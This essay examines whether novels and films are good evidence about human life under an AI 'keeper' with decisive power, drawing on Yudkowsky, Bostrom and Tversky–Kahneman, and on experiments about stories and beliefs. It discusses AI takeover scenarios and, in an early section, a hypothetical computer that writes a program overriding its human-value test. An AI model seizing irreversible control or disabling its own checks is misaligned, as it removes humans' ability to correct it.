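# Fiction as Evidence About Human Life Under an AI Keeper

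## What is an AI keeper, and why are stories used to picture one?

An AI keeper is an artificial intelligence that holds decisive power over human beings and keeps them alive. Nobody has built or lived under one. In November 1970, Life magazine attributed a much-quoted picture of such a life to Marvin Minsky, an MIT researcher who helped found the field of artificial intelligence. Speaking of intelligent computers, he reportedly said, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

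### The remark about pets

The remark appears near the end of *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a long feature about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. By then the article had turned from the robot to human dependence on computers. Darrach wrote that researchers expected officials to give computers nearly complete control of the economy. The Defense Department might do the same with military strategy, and diplomats with foreign policy. If one of these computers ever put its own efficiency above its duty to people, it could destroy the social order or humanity itself. The article then quotes Minsky, who said that once computers had control, people might never get it back. They would survive at the computers' "sufferance" and, if lucky, be kept as pets.

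The remark has since appeared in philosophy. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) opens with it, presents it as Minsky's famous reply to a question about humanity's future with computers, and cites Darrach. Darrach's article contains no such question, only the worry about computers in charge of economies and arsenals. The article does contain the remark, so the citation is accurate to that extent, but the attribution to Minsky is only as reliable as Darrach's reporting.

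Darrach is an unreliable source. Muehlhauser (2016) collected complaints against him in a study of early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. The historian Pamela McCorduck reports that AI researchers felt they were victims of "outright lies". She quotes Bert Raphael, a leader of the Shakey robot project, who said that many of the quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context". Darrach also misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

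McCorduck says that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal to the article, denying quotations attributed to him. Another historian, Daniel Crevier, and a later interview with Minsky both identify one of these, a forecast that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would arrive in three to eight years. Minsky called that one "made up". The denials that Muehlhauser gathered don't mention the line about pets, and in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal, so it is unknown whether Minsky disputed that line too.

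A variant of the line adds to the uncertainty. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* reports, without giving a source, that Minsky said in about 1967 that "within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets". This version predicts the opposite fate, since the machines don't keep people at all. Even a genuine quotation might not have been a considered forecast. The science writer John Horgan (2026) recalls in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* that before he visited Minsky in 1993, a former associate warned him about Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances" and advised him to use nothing that Minsky would not say three times. The remark is best treated as an image of unknown authorship.

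### The terms, and four possible fates

A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. In a 1959 report that Muehlhauser quotes, the mathematician I. J. Good described one route to it. People build a machine that can design a better one, which designs a better one still, and so on without further human work. Darrach attributed much the same idea to Minsky's colleagues at MIT. Sparrow adds that these improvements might happen too quickly for anyone to interrupt, because an AI's intelligence probably depends on its software. He also notes that many computer scientists thought the discussion silly when he wrote, and he assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible. Discussions of AI keepers likewise consider what would follow if such a machine arrived and took control.

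A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its makers or humanity wanted. In an early example from Darrach's article, engineers program a computer to test its important decisions for their value to human beings. But the computer can also write programs, and it writes one that overrides the test. It could do this without being hostile to anyone.

In the definition of a keeper, "decisive" power is power that people cannot take back. A machine could hold such power even if it had an off switch. In Darrach's report, Minsky compared switching off a system that runs a country's economy to cutting off the country's food supply, and added that a rival nation with a working system would then have the country at its mercy.

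A custodial outcome is a future in which humans survive under an AI keeper. Their lives may be comfortable or wretched, and the keeper may or may not be misaligned.

Once a machine has this kind of power, four broad fates are possible for the people under it. The machine could kill them. It could leave them alone, without feeding, guarding or confining anybody. It could keep them, sustaining their lives through maintenance or protection on terms it sets. Or it could serve them well because it shares their aims.

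These fates can overlap. A machine that took over nearly all the land and sunlight on Earth and set aside a fenced remainder for humans would be leaving them alone in one sense and keeping them in another. Keeping and serving are even harder to tell apart. An AI that shares human aims may also hold decisive power, which would make it a keeper by definition. This is why Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence would leave people in the position of pets. An AI serves people well when they live by their own purposes, and merely keeps them when they live under its purposes, which may or may not leave room for theirs.

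The fates can also mix. A machine could kill most people and keep the rest.

### Three questions about keeping

Whether an AI would keep humans, why it would do so and how their lives would go are separate questions, and evidence on one is often no evidence on the others. The history of horses shows why they need separate answers. People sometimes find it reassuring that there are still horses even though cars replaced them. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, an answer to readers on a website about the danger of superintelligence, uses the same history as a warning.

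The number of horses fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910. A species can therefore survive a change that most of its members do not, so even if an AI would keep humans, there is still the question of how many. An equal fall in today's human population would leave well under two billion people. The number of horses would have fallen further if people had been able to buy artificial horses that were cheaper, easier to ride and more affectionate than real ones.

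The answer gives two reasons why the remaining horses survived. Some were still useful, for instance in farm work and sport, and others had owners who loved horses. By analogy, people would have to remain useful to a superintelligence, or it would have to care about them in particular. Usefulness looks like the weaker hope, because a sufficiently advanced machine could find more efficient uses for the matter and energy that humans take up. According to the website, rushed development would be unlikely to produce a machine that cares, though other writers dispute this. The argument is helpful whichever side is right, because it shows that anyone who expects an AI to keep humans needs to explain why it would.

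The argument includes nothing about how the surviving horses lived, and it doesn't depend on that. A pony hauling coal underground and a hunting horse with a devoted owner both count as horses that people kept.

An AI keeper's motives would affect how well people lived. A keeper that wanted human labour would have reason to keep workers healthy for as long as their labour was useful. One that wanted specimens for study might need only a few thousand people and have no reason to care about their comfort. But knowing the motive would still leave much of daily life undetermined. Plenty of people love their dogs and still leave them alone all day, neuter them and decide when they die.

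The remark in Life is cautiously worded ("if we're lucky", "might"), but the word "pets" implies answers to all three questions. A pet has an owner who chose to keep it, usually out of affection, and most listeners will picture a warm house and a full bowl. These associations come from what people already know about cats and dogs rather than from the idea of a machine with decisive power.

### Why stories fill the gap

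Forecasters normally look for past cases and count how they turned out. There are no past cases of life under an AI keeper, so people turn to comparisons, but each of the usual ones fails in an important way.

People bred pets over many generations to suit human households. Humans have no such history with machines, so how easily a dog adapts to its owner is a poor guide to how a person would adapt to an AI keeper. The comparison with horses is limited because cars only partly replaced them. Cars took over transport but left horses some farm work and sport, whereas a superintelligence could, by definition, outdo people at nearly every intellectual task, and perhaps build machines for the physical ones.

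Zoo animals seem a closer comparison, since a zoo feeds and protects animals it doesn't release. But a tiger can't find out that it is in a zoo, read the plans for its enclosure, or talk with the other tigers about life before the zoo. People under a keeper could presumably do all of this, and much of what they felt about their position might come from doing so.

Unlike the animal comparisons, the comparison with colonized peoples shows human minds under someone else's power. It differs from rule by a superintelligence because colonial rulers had no greater native ability than the people they ruled. Those people could learn the rulers' languages, laws and weapons, and many of them eventually drove the rulers out. If the ruler is a superintelligence, it has greater native ability, and people might never close that gap through study alone.

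Unlike the comparisons, a novel about a machine in charge of humanity has to show people with human minds living under a ruler far more capable than they are. The novelist also has to settle matters that an analyst can leave blank, such as who gives the orders, what the machine wants and what a person does there on an ordinary morning. The answers are invented rather than observed, but they fit together, and a complete picture is attractive to someone who has nothing else to look at. Stories also give people a shared reference, because two people who have seen the same film can refer to a whole imagined society by its title.

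People have long used stories to picture AI, even when reporting on real machines. Darrach compared the robot Shakey with the robots on television. When Minsky's forecast alarmed him, he wondered whether he had fallen for "a clever piece of science fiction". He also described researchers who feared that their godsend might become a Golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend. American Heritage credits Russell Beale, whom it calls a pioneer of the field, with the joke that AI is "the attempt to get real machines to behave like the ones in the movies".

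But stories also have to hold an audience, and this shapes what they show. A narrative demand is a feature that a work needs for this purpose, whether or not it is likely in reality. Darrach's article, though presented as fact, is a small example. It begins with the reporter hurrying down a corridor after the robot, which rolls along at about four miles an hour, looks into one room after another and finds its block. Raphael told McCorduck that his team was changing computer systems throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him. If Raphael was right, the robot was idle during the visit, which would have been hard to use as the opening of a magazine feature.

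A legible motive is one that a human reader recognizes at once, such as love, hatred or pride. Darrach describes Aldous, a program by the psychologist John Loehlin, in which "love" made the computer signal approach, "fear" made it signal withdrawal and "anger" made it signal attack. The program only selected among three signals, but the labels let a reader follow it immediately. Darrach also gives the example of a computer that countermands its ethical instructions. He writes that there "need be no question of computer malice" in such a case, which removes the motive a reader would expect and offers none as familiar. The line about pets, soon afterwards in the same article, again suggests a familiar motive, an owner's affection.

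## What is wrong with treating a story as evidence?

Generalizing from fictional evidence means drawing conclusions about the real world from statements "invented and selected for the purpose of writing fiction", as defined in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning. People can make this mistake without believing the story, and hardly anyone who pictures an AI keeper from a film thinks the film is true. According to the entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, named the mistake in a 2003 talk. He gave the full argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007).

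Yudkowsky complained that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, the first thing he heard more than half the time was a mention of the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. *The Matrix* is about AI keepers, since its machines keep the human race alive in capsules. Some people defended these comparisons by arguing that nobody claims the films are true, but science fiction writers have already put effort into imagining the future, and we may as well use their work.

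### One line through the future

Yudkowsky argues that even the most diligent science fiction writers are storytellers first, and that storytelling and forecasting have different requirements. A novelist might conclude that a keeper would probably ignore people entirely, but the novelist would still need events to write about.

A reader who knows this could try to correct for it, perhaps by discounting the heroics. Yudkowsky thinks that this isn't enough, because a story can't express a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possibility. A forecaster who doesn't know how a keeper would house people can put 40 percent on one arrangement and 30 percent on another, and leave the rest open, but a novelist has to choose one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which a hero boards an alien ship carrying a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30 percent probability,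 a crowbar with 20 percent, a black discus with 45 percent, and something else with 5 percent.

Yudkowsky writes that the characters in a story can be ignorant, but the author can't say "I don't know". Yet that is the honest answer to most questions about daily life under an AI keeper. Some novelists do leave an ending open or tell several versions of the same events, but they don't tell the reader how likely each version is.

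### Many details under one label

A writer's choices add up to many details, which people then refer to by one short name. Yudkowsky says this creates the illusion of a single package. "A *Matrix* future" is a long list of claims that would all have to be true together, though it sounds like one possibility.

The chance that all the claims on such a list are true can't be higher than the chance that any one of them is. Any world in which a machine keeps people in capsules and feeds them dreams is also a world in which a machine keeps people in capsules. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed how readily people break this rule. They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates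 which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 percent of the students chose it.

Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. They argued that people judge probability by resemblance, and the feminist detail makes the description look more like Linda. When they dropped the character sketch and mentioned only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got the order right.

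The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". In a new group of 75, 57 percent still rated the longer description as more likely. When asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56 percent of students picked the longer one. Training helped more. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 percent made the mistake on a rating scale. Other psychologists still think that ordinary conversational meaning explains a good part of these results, but it seems unlikely to explain all of them.

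Another experiment is closer to what novelists do. Students read about Mr. P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling, whom the police were investigating, and ranked several possible findings by probability. Half of the students saw the finding that he had killed an employee, and the other half saw that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". The second finding must be less probable because it excludes every other reason for the killing, such as revenge or self-defence. Yet 50 percent of the students who saw the motive ranked the killing above the possibility that Mr. P. was a drug addict, compared with 23 percent of those who didn't. The same effect would make "the AI keeps people alive because it is lonely" sound more likely than "the AI keeps people alive", though Tversky and Kahneman asked nothing about machines.

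Professional forecasters did no better. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events, so participants rated the narrower event more than three times as probable. Students showed a smaller effect in the same direction, estimating a 2.2 percent chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than a thousand people and a 3.1 percent chance of a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood.

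No forecaster saw both questions, so none of them contradicted themselves. This is why Tversky and Kahneman call these results "conjunction errors" and keep the word "fallacy" for people who compare the two statements directly. The mention of Poland may also have reminded forecasters of a route to a diplomatic break that the other group had overlooked, in which case the lower estimate was the worse one. A novel could help its readers in the same way. But a reader who learns of a new route to an outcome should raise the estimate for the outcome in general, and keep the estimate for the novel's version below it.

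Suppose that a machine has already taken control and is keeping people alive. In an invented story about it, the machine keeps most of the population, moves them into sealed cities, speaks to them in a single voice, acts out of affection, hides how its rule began, and finally faces a rebellion by the few who find out. Suppose also that these six details have chances of 70, 50, 60, 40, 50 and 30 percent, each assuming the earlier ones are true. These figures are made up, and none of them makes its detail look far-fetched. The chance that all six are true is their product, about 1.3 percent, or one in eighty. Most readers would probably feel that the rebellion completes the story, but adding it lowers the story's probability by more than two-thirds, from 4.2 percent to 1.3 percent.

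This low figure counts against the sealed cities but has little bearing on custodial outcomes in general. A custodial outcome could happen in thousands of ways, most of which nobody has written about, and their probabilities add up. The probability of a detailed story about extinction would fall just as fast with each added detail.

### One hundred halvings

Yudkowsky also argues that someone who begins by asking whether AIs will put us into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has jumped to a "100-bit proposition" without the 98 bits of evidence needed to make it worth considering.

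A bit, in this sense, is one halving of the possibilities. If every way the future could go were on a list, all equally likely, evidence that ruled out half of them would be worth one bit. Ten bits leave one possibility in 1,024, and twenty leave about one in a million. Singling out a 100-bit proposition takes a hundred halvings, so the list would need about 1.3 × 10^30 entries. A detail with an even chance of being true adds one bit to a proposition, and a detail with one chance in four adds two. Together, the six details of the sealed cities add a little over six bits.

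After 98 halvings, four entries remain, and two more halvings leave one. Almost all of the halvings therefore go into reducing the list to a few serious candidates. A person who asks "*The Matrix*, yes or no?" acts as if somebody had already done this. If a film is the only reason the capsules came up, they deserve no more attention than any other entry. Yudkowsky's figure of a hundred is illustrative, not measured, but his argument holds as long as the number is large.

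One difficulty is that people must think of the possible outcomes before they can list them. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, and novels might do this too. But thinking of a possibility is much easier than finding out how it ranks against the others.

The starting question also shapes the conversation that follows. Yudkowsky says journalists asked him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, but never told him it would be like *2001*. He compares this to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich. Anyone who picks an answer has accepted that these are the options. A conversation that starts from *The Matrix* moves on to robot armies and who would or should win. People then don't discuss how many kinds of mind an AI could have, or how much the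 result depends on how it starts out. The equivalent question about an AI keeper is whether it would be a kind or cruel master, and both answers assume that it would have feelings about people.

### Remembering a film as if it had happened

In the *Terminator* films, machines start a nuclear war on August 29, 1997. Yudkowsky points out that people who had seen the films didn't spend that day in fallout shelters. Yet when he said "Suppose we build a very smart AI", people would ask, didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*? This sounded to him exactly like asking whether it had led to nuclear war on Alpha Centauri, or to the fall of an Italian city-state in the fourteenth century. They were treating the film as a historical case, something that had happened elsewhere and might happen again.

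He suggests that this comes from the ordinary way people learn from examples. Someone who has seen three zebras forms a category for zebras and expects the next one to be like them. In the same way, a viewer who has seen three Borg, the part-machine people of *Star Trek*, forms a category for people with computers in their brains and expects them to be cold and to walk with heavy steps, even though none of the examples were real.

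Yudkowsky caught himself doing this too. In a discussion about the future of intelligence, someone remarked that the novelist Vernor Vinge didn't seem to expect much from connecting brains to computers. They cited Tunç Blumenthal, who is the most advanced of the travellers in *Marooned in Realtime* but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled. Then he realized that he was using a fictional character's injuries to argue about real technology.

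These are anecdotes, and they depend partly on how Yudkowsky interpreted people's tone of voice. Experiments are a better guide to how much a film changes its viewers' beliefs.

### The ideas that never become stories

Even if every story were a sensible guess, the stories that reach an audience would be an unrepresentative sample. Yudkowsky takes this point from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named the good-story bias in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of threats to humanity's survival and potential. Bostrom argues that if films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, they should suspect themselves of overrating the futures that make good stories, because those feel familiar. His example is a film in which humankind goes extinct without warning and no other civilization replaces it. He writes that this may be much more probable than human heroes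 driving off an invasion of robot warriors, but "it wouldn't be much fun to watch". People who never see such a film may come to think sudden extinction is far-fetched.

Bostrom says the bias could be quite powerful, but he doesn't measure it, and he calls the data on how people misjudge risks ambiguous. He also mentions exceptions to fiction's apparent preference for happy endings, such as *Dr. Strangelove* and Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*. The Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, describes the bias slightly differently, as a habit of shaping predictions until they sound good as stories. A forecaster could have this habit without having seen any films about robots.

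Bostrom uses extinction as his example, but his survey also covers disasters in which human life continues and humanity's potential is permanently lost. Many custodial outcomes would fit that description, and some, such as three centuries in a fenced reserve whose owner never speaks, would be very dull to watch and hard to sell as a film.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that, if a machine takes control, there is a 5 percent chance of a hateful keeper, a 15 percent chance of a smothering one that protects people from everything, and an 80 percent chance of something indifferent or incomprehensible. Suppose also that writers have 10,000 ideas in these proportions. They turn 1 in 10 of the ideas about hateful and smothering keepers into stories, but only 1 in 200 of the others, because it is hard to build a plot around a machine that ignores everyone.

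| Outcome | Assumed true chance | Ideas | Ideas that become stories | Stories | Share of all stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful keeper | 5% | 500 | 1 in 10 | 50 | 20.8% |
| Smothering keeper | 15% | 1,500 | 1 in 10 | 150 | 62.5% |
| Indifferent or incomprehensible | 80% | 8,000 | 1 in 200 | 40 | 16.7% |

Someone who read all 240 stories and took them as a fair sample would put the chance of an indifferent or incomprehensible outcome at about 17 percent, when the true figure is 80. They would also overestimate the chances of both hateful and smothering keepers by a factor of about four, even though no author in the example has made a mistake or lied.

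A reader who knew the rates could recover the original proportions by multiplying the 50 and the 150 by ten and the 40 by two hundred, but real readers don't know the rates. Bostrom suggests a rougher correction, which is to give boring possibilities somewhat more credence and dramatic ones somewhat less. That makes sense for people whose estimates have come from stories. It would be a mistake for someone who had reached an estimate by studying how machines acquire goals, because a possibility doesn't become less likely when it appears in a film.

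### How far a story should move an estimate

The example overstates the value of fiction as evidence because it assumes that writers imagine outcomes in proportion to their true chances, which writers can't know. If the future held only hateful keepers, or none at all, today's novelists would probably be writing much the same books.

The standard measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if a claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. To update an estimate, a person multiplies the odds by this ratio. A reader who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of hateful keepers starts with odds of 1 to 19. If the same novels would exist whether or not hateful keepers are coming, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 19, no matter how many novels there are or how good they are. A ratio of 1 doesn't lower the odds either. People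 who dismiss a danger because it sounds like *The Terminator* are also letting a film change their estimate.

The ratio could differ from 1 if engineers set out to build what they had read about, or if an author understood the subject well enough for the plot to reflect how things are likely to go. Yudkowsky accepts the second possibility. He writes that it would be fair to say Vinge made Tunç a crippled character, perhaps because of what he really expected from the technology and perhaps for some unrelated reason. Saying this would give Vinge's choice "an appropriate weight of evidence". The inference then has two steps, from the plot to Vinge's beliefs and from those beliefs to the world, and either can fail.

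Suppose a thoughtful author's novel warrants a ratio of 1.2. The reader's 5 percent then rises only to 5.9 percent. Ten such novels would raise it to about 25 percent if their authors had reached their views independently. But science fiction writers read one another, so ten novels about hateful keepers may contain little more evidence than one.

People who argue from fiction sometimes treat an invented event as an observation, and sometimes give weak evidence too much weight. Yudkowsky's name for the fallacy, generalizing from fictional evidence, fits only the first mistake well. "Tunç was crippled" is an example of the first, and it is a mistake whatever weight anyone gives it. "Vinge has thought about this, and he made Tunç weak" is an acceptable but weak argument, and it goes wrong only when someone gives it too much weight. A reader commenting on *Learning from counterfactuals* (Gyrodiot,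 2020), a post about what people take from events that never happened, sees no reason to treat fictional evidence differently from real evidence "as long as you don't mix up the referents". This is close to Yudkowsky's own position, because a reader who keeps the referents apart will take a novel as evidence about the novel and its author, and will need some further reason to believe anything about machines.

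Even an author's considered forecast can be wrong. George Orwell was a close observer of politics, and Armstrong (2013), in *Orwell and fictional evidence for dictatorship stability*, calls *Nineteen Eighty-Four* brilliant and useful. But he also notes that Orwell wrongly expected Britain's pre-1939 democracy not to survive the war, and that the novel didn't predict the course communism took. One author's errors don't show how reliable such forecasts are in general. Admirers of science fiction can point to successes, such as Jules Verne's fairly accurate travel time to the Moon, though a fair count would have to include all the forecasts people have forgotten. A novelist writing about an AI keeper also lacks the kind of real examples that Orwell had in the dictatorships of his time.

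## Do stories change what people believe about machines?

Bostrom's argument about the good-story bias holds only if films and novels shape people's expectations. Psychologists have been testing whether they do since at least the 1990s, mostly with stories about ordinary life. A few researchers have since used films about robots and oppressive governments.

These studies measured different things, so their results are easy to misread. Some measured beliefs about facts, such as who did what in American history, and others measured attitudes, meaning whether people approve of something or want it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom worried mostly about probability estimates, which few of these studies measured. Those estimates can differ from attitudes, since a person can hate the idea of robot soldiers without expecting to see any.

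A survey can show that science fiction fans hold unusual views, but they may have become fans because of those views. An experiment that randomly assigns people to watch different films can rule that out.

### False facts in ordinary stories

Paul Revere is famous for riding out to warn that the British were coming. Students who have read a story in which Patrick Henry makes the ride are more likely to answer "Patrick Henry" when asked in a general knowledge quiz who made the ride. The quiz doesn't refer to the story and comes with a warning against guessing. Some students make this kind of mistake about things they know. *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors* (Eslick, Fazio and Marsh, 2011) describes the effect as robust, even for errors that contradict well-known facts.

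Beliefs about how the world works can shift in the same way. An influential 1997 experiment by Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis used a story containing assertions that weren't central to its plot. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007), Appel and Richter gave 81 people either a story containing true and false assertions about real-world topics or a control story. The false assertions had large effects on readers' beliefs immediately, and even larger effects in a group that answered two weeks later. Readers were less certain of their beliefs just after reading, but their certainty was back to its usual level after two weeks. Appel and Richter took this to mean that readers had merged the story's claims with the rest of their knowledge.

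Psychologists call an effect that grows with time a sleeper effect. They first noticed this surprising pattern among American soldiers who had seen army propaganda. One explanation is that people forget the reason to distrust a message sooner than the message itself. A novel's reader might likewise remember a claim but forget that it came from a novel, which would fit Yudkowsky's complaint that people cite films as if they were historical cases. But sleeper effects are hard to reproduce, and 81 people is a small sample to spread over several groups. It is safer to conclude that a story's effects can last two weeks than that they grow.

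A single narrative message was also more persuasive than other kinds of message in a meta-analysis of 14 studies, which tested 2,834 people immediately and 2,459 later. The meta-analysis compared formats, so it doesn't show how much either format changed people's initial views.

In 2000, Green and Brock published an experiment in which people read a story about a psychiatric patient who murders a child. The readers came away with more negative beliefs about psychiatric patients in general. A *Star Trek* viewer who judges real machines by the Borg is similarly drawing conclusions about a real group from fictional characters.

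Green and Brock called the experience of becoming lost in a story "transportation," and many researchers think it explains why stories persuade. A researcher who studies the effects of stories writes in The Conversation's *Could The Hunger Games turn your teen into a revolutionary* that how deeply readers are absorbed strongly affects how much their attitudes change. If so, the most gripping novel about an AI keeper would have the most influence, regardless of how well its author understood AI.

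### Whether warnings help

People who argue from films usually know that the films are fiction, so it matters whether this knowledge protects them from the films' errors. Marsh and Fazio (2006) tested this in three experiments in *Learning errors from fiction*. In the first, they warned students that the stories contained errors. The students then gave fewer wrong answers taken from the stories, but they also made fewer errors on questions unrelated to the stories. The warning had made them more cautious about answering in general, without reducing their reliance on the stories or helping them pick out what was false.

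In their second experiment, Marsh and Fazio tested whether the students were too busy following the plot to check the facts. They warned everyone and gave some students stories written for sixth-graders, who are about eleven or twelve. The easier text should have left more attention for checking, but it made no difference.

Only the third method, in which readers had to look for an error after every sentence, reduced their later mistakes, and it didn't eliminate them. According to a summary by Dreyer (2013) on a research blog about the psychology of fiction, readers still repeated 5 percent of the errors they had spotted while reading. Other researchers have asked people to recall the correct facts either a week before reading or just before, and this didn't eliminate the effect either.

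A general reminder that "it's only a story" probably does little against errors of this kind, because people reading a novel for pleasure don't stop to check each sentence. These errors are small background details, such as a passing remark about Patrick Henry, that a reader has no reason to examine. Everyone who watches *The Matrix*, however, notices that machines have taken over the world and knows that this is made up. The evidence on warnings therefore applies better to what a story takes for granted than to its premise. A viewer might reject the machines' victory as fantasy and still absorb the assumption that a ruling machine would have a single voice and strong feelings about people.

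A fantastic setting may make people less likely to rely on information from a story. Rapp and colleagues placed information in either a fantastic story or a more ordinary one and then asked real-world questions. People used information from both kinds of story, but less often from the fantastic ones. Most stories about AI keepers have fantastic settings, so experiments with everyday settings probably overstate how much these stories affect factual beliefs.

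### A film about a robot

*Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to the subject of AI keepers. In it, 56 German students watched one of two full-length films, chosen at random. Twenty-nine saw *Robot and Frank*, a gentle comedy-drama in which an ageing jewel thief with slight dementia becomes friends with his household service robot. The other 27 saw *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which is about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine and does not involve robots.

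Afterwards, the students rated on a five-point scale how clear an idea they had of humanlike robots that help elderly people. Those who had seen the robot film scored one point higher. When the students answered again online, about sixteen days later on average, the gap was 0.97 points. With so few participants, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 points, but even 0.5 would be a lot for one evening's viewing.

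The film changed how well the students felt they understood such robots. They agreed or disagreed that they could, for example, name several chores for a robot to do, but nobody checked whether their ideas were accurate. A screenwriter decides what a robot can do and then shows it doing those things competently for an hour and a half, so viewers would naturally feel better informed, even if the screenwriter had got everything wrong.

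The film had no detectable overall effect on whether students wanted to use such a robot. The difference was 0.16 points just after the film and 0.12 two weeks later, both well within what chance would produce. Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that robots fitted their own values, and those students were more willing to use one. The film's effect on clarity was tested by random assignment, but the later links are correlations, and somebody who liked robots from the start might score highly on all of the questions. The conclusion that science fiction leads to greater acceptance of a technology therefore goes further than the overall comparison allows. Appel and colleagues are more careful in their discussion, where they suggest that the sample may have been too small to reveal an overall effect or that a clearer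 idea of a robot puts some people off.

The results for absorption also did not fit the theory neatly. Students found the two films almost equally absorbing, and how absorbed they reported being did not change the robot film's effects. The small sample could again be the reason. The control film contained no robots, so a documentary about care robots might have made students' ideas just as clear.

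### Killer robots

Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons, which would let machines decide whom to target, call them "killer robots". Their critics say the phrase draws on fears from the movies. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, tested this in a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans and reported the results on the blog Duck of Minerva. Half were asked about "killer robots" and half about "autonomous weapons". Nearly 40 percent of respondents strongly opposed the weapons, and the two groups' answers differed by less than the survey's margin of error.

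Carpenter and Kevin Young followed this up with an experiment, published in 2018 and summarized on the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered them after. The reminder had no significant effect on the sample as a whole, and neither did using the phrase "killer robots". But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the most devoted viewers were even more opposed if the film questions came first.

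Young and Carpenter conclude that killer robot fiction has no significant effect on the general population, but their experiment can't fully support that. It varied only a phrase and a reminder of films, and nearly everyone in the sample had already absorbed decades of those films. If *The Terminator* had made all Americans somewhat more afraid of armed machines, a survey that mentioned films to half of them would find no difference between the halves. The finding about devoted viewers, on the other hand, could overstate the influence of films. The order of the questions was random, so the reminder may really have affected these viewers, but their stronger opposition to armed machines in general could have come before they watched the films. The reminder's effect also appeared only in this small part of the sample, where chance findings are more common.

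In other surveys, people who watch more science fiction tend to be more favourable towards AI, gene editing and robotic space probes. This may mean that frightening films don't simply make viewers hostile to technology, or that people who like new technology choose to watch them.

An online survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024 came closer to measuring probability estimates. Respondents rated their support for two technologies that don't exist, copying human minds into computers and making other planets habitable, and how likely people were to develop them. Support for copying minds, on a scale from 0 to 4, rose by 0.31 points with each step up a four-step scale of how often respondents watched science fiction. Likelihood ratings, on a scale from 0 to 3, varied much less with viewing. The rating for habitable planets rose by 0.08 points per step, so daily viewers were only about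 a quarter of a point above people who rarely watched. For copying minds, there was no significant overall link between viewing and likelihood. Following science and technology news was associated with a larger difference in likelihood ratings, 0.29 points per step for both technologies.

These correlations come from a single survey that asked for answers from "very unlikely" to "very likely" rather than percentages. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a change in attitude brings an equal change in expectation.

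### Stories about tyranny

A custodial outcome could be a kind of dictatorship, so experiments on political fiction are relevant even though they involve human rulers. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three such experiments, with 272 adults recruited online, 408 students from 28 American colleges, and 293 students at one university. Some participants read a passage from *The Hunger Games*, in which oppressed people rise up against a cruel government, and watched about eighteen minutes of clips from the films, while others read and watched nothing. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how justified various actions would be against a government that people see as unjust.

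The following averages combine the three experiments and cover 550 people.

| Action | No story | *The Hunger Games* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 | −1 |
| Property damage | 28 | 34 | +6 |
| Cyber-attacks | 30 | 34 | +5 |
| Violent protest | 21 | 27 | +6 |
| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 | +7 |

The figures are rounded, so one difference looks off by a point. The story made people somewhat more accepting of violent and destructive resistance, though most still rated it well below the midpoint of the scale. It did not change their view of peaceful disobedience. In the first experiment, a second dystopian series, *Divergent*, had a similar effect on views of violent action.

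In the second experiment, Jones and Paris showed another group violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which contain car crashes and fistfights but no tyranny. They report in Good Authority that these scenes produced no significant change, so screen violence alone doesn't explain the result. In the third, one group saw news reports and footage of the violent protests in Thailand in 2013 and 2014. The people who had seen *The Hunger Games* were seven points more willing than this group to justify violent protest, although the events in Thailand involved comparable violence and a real government.

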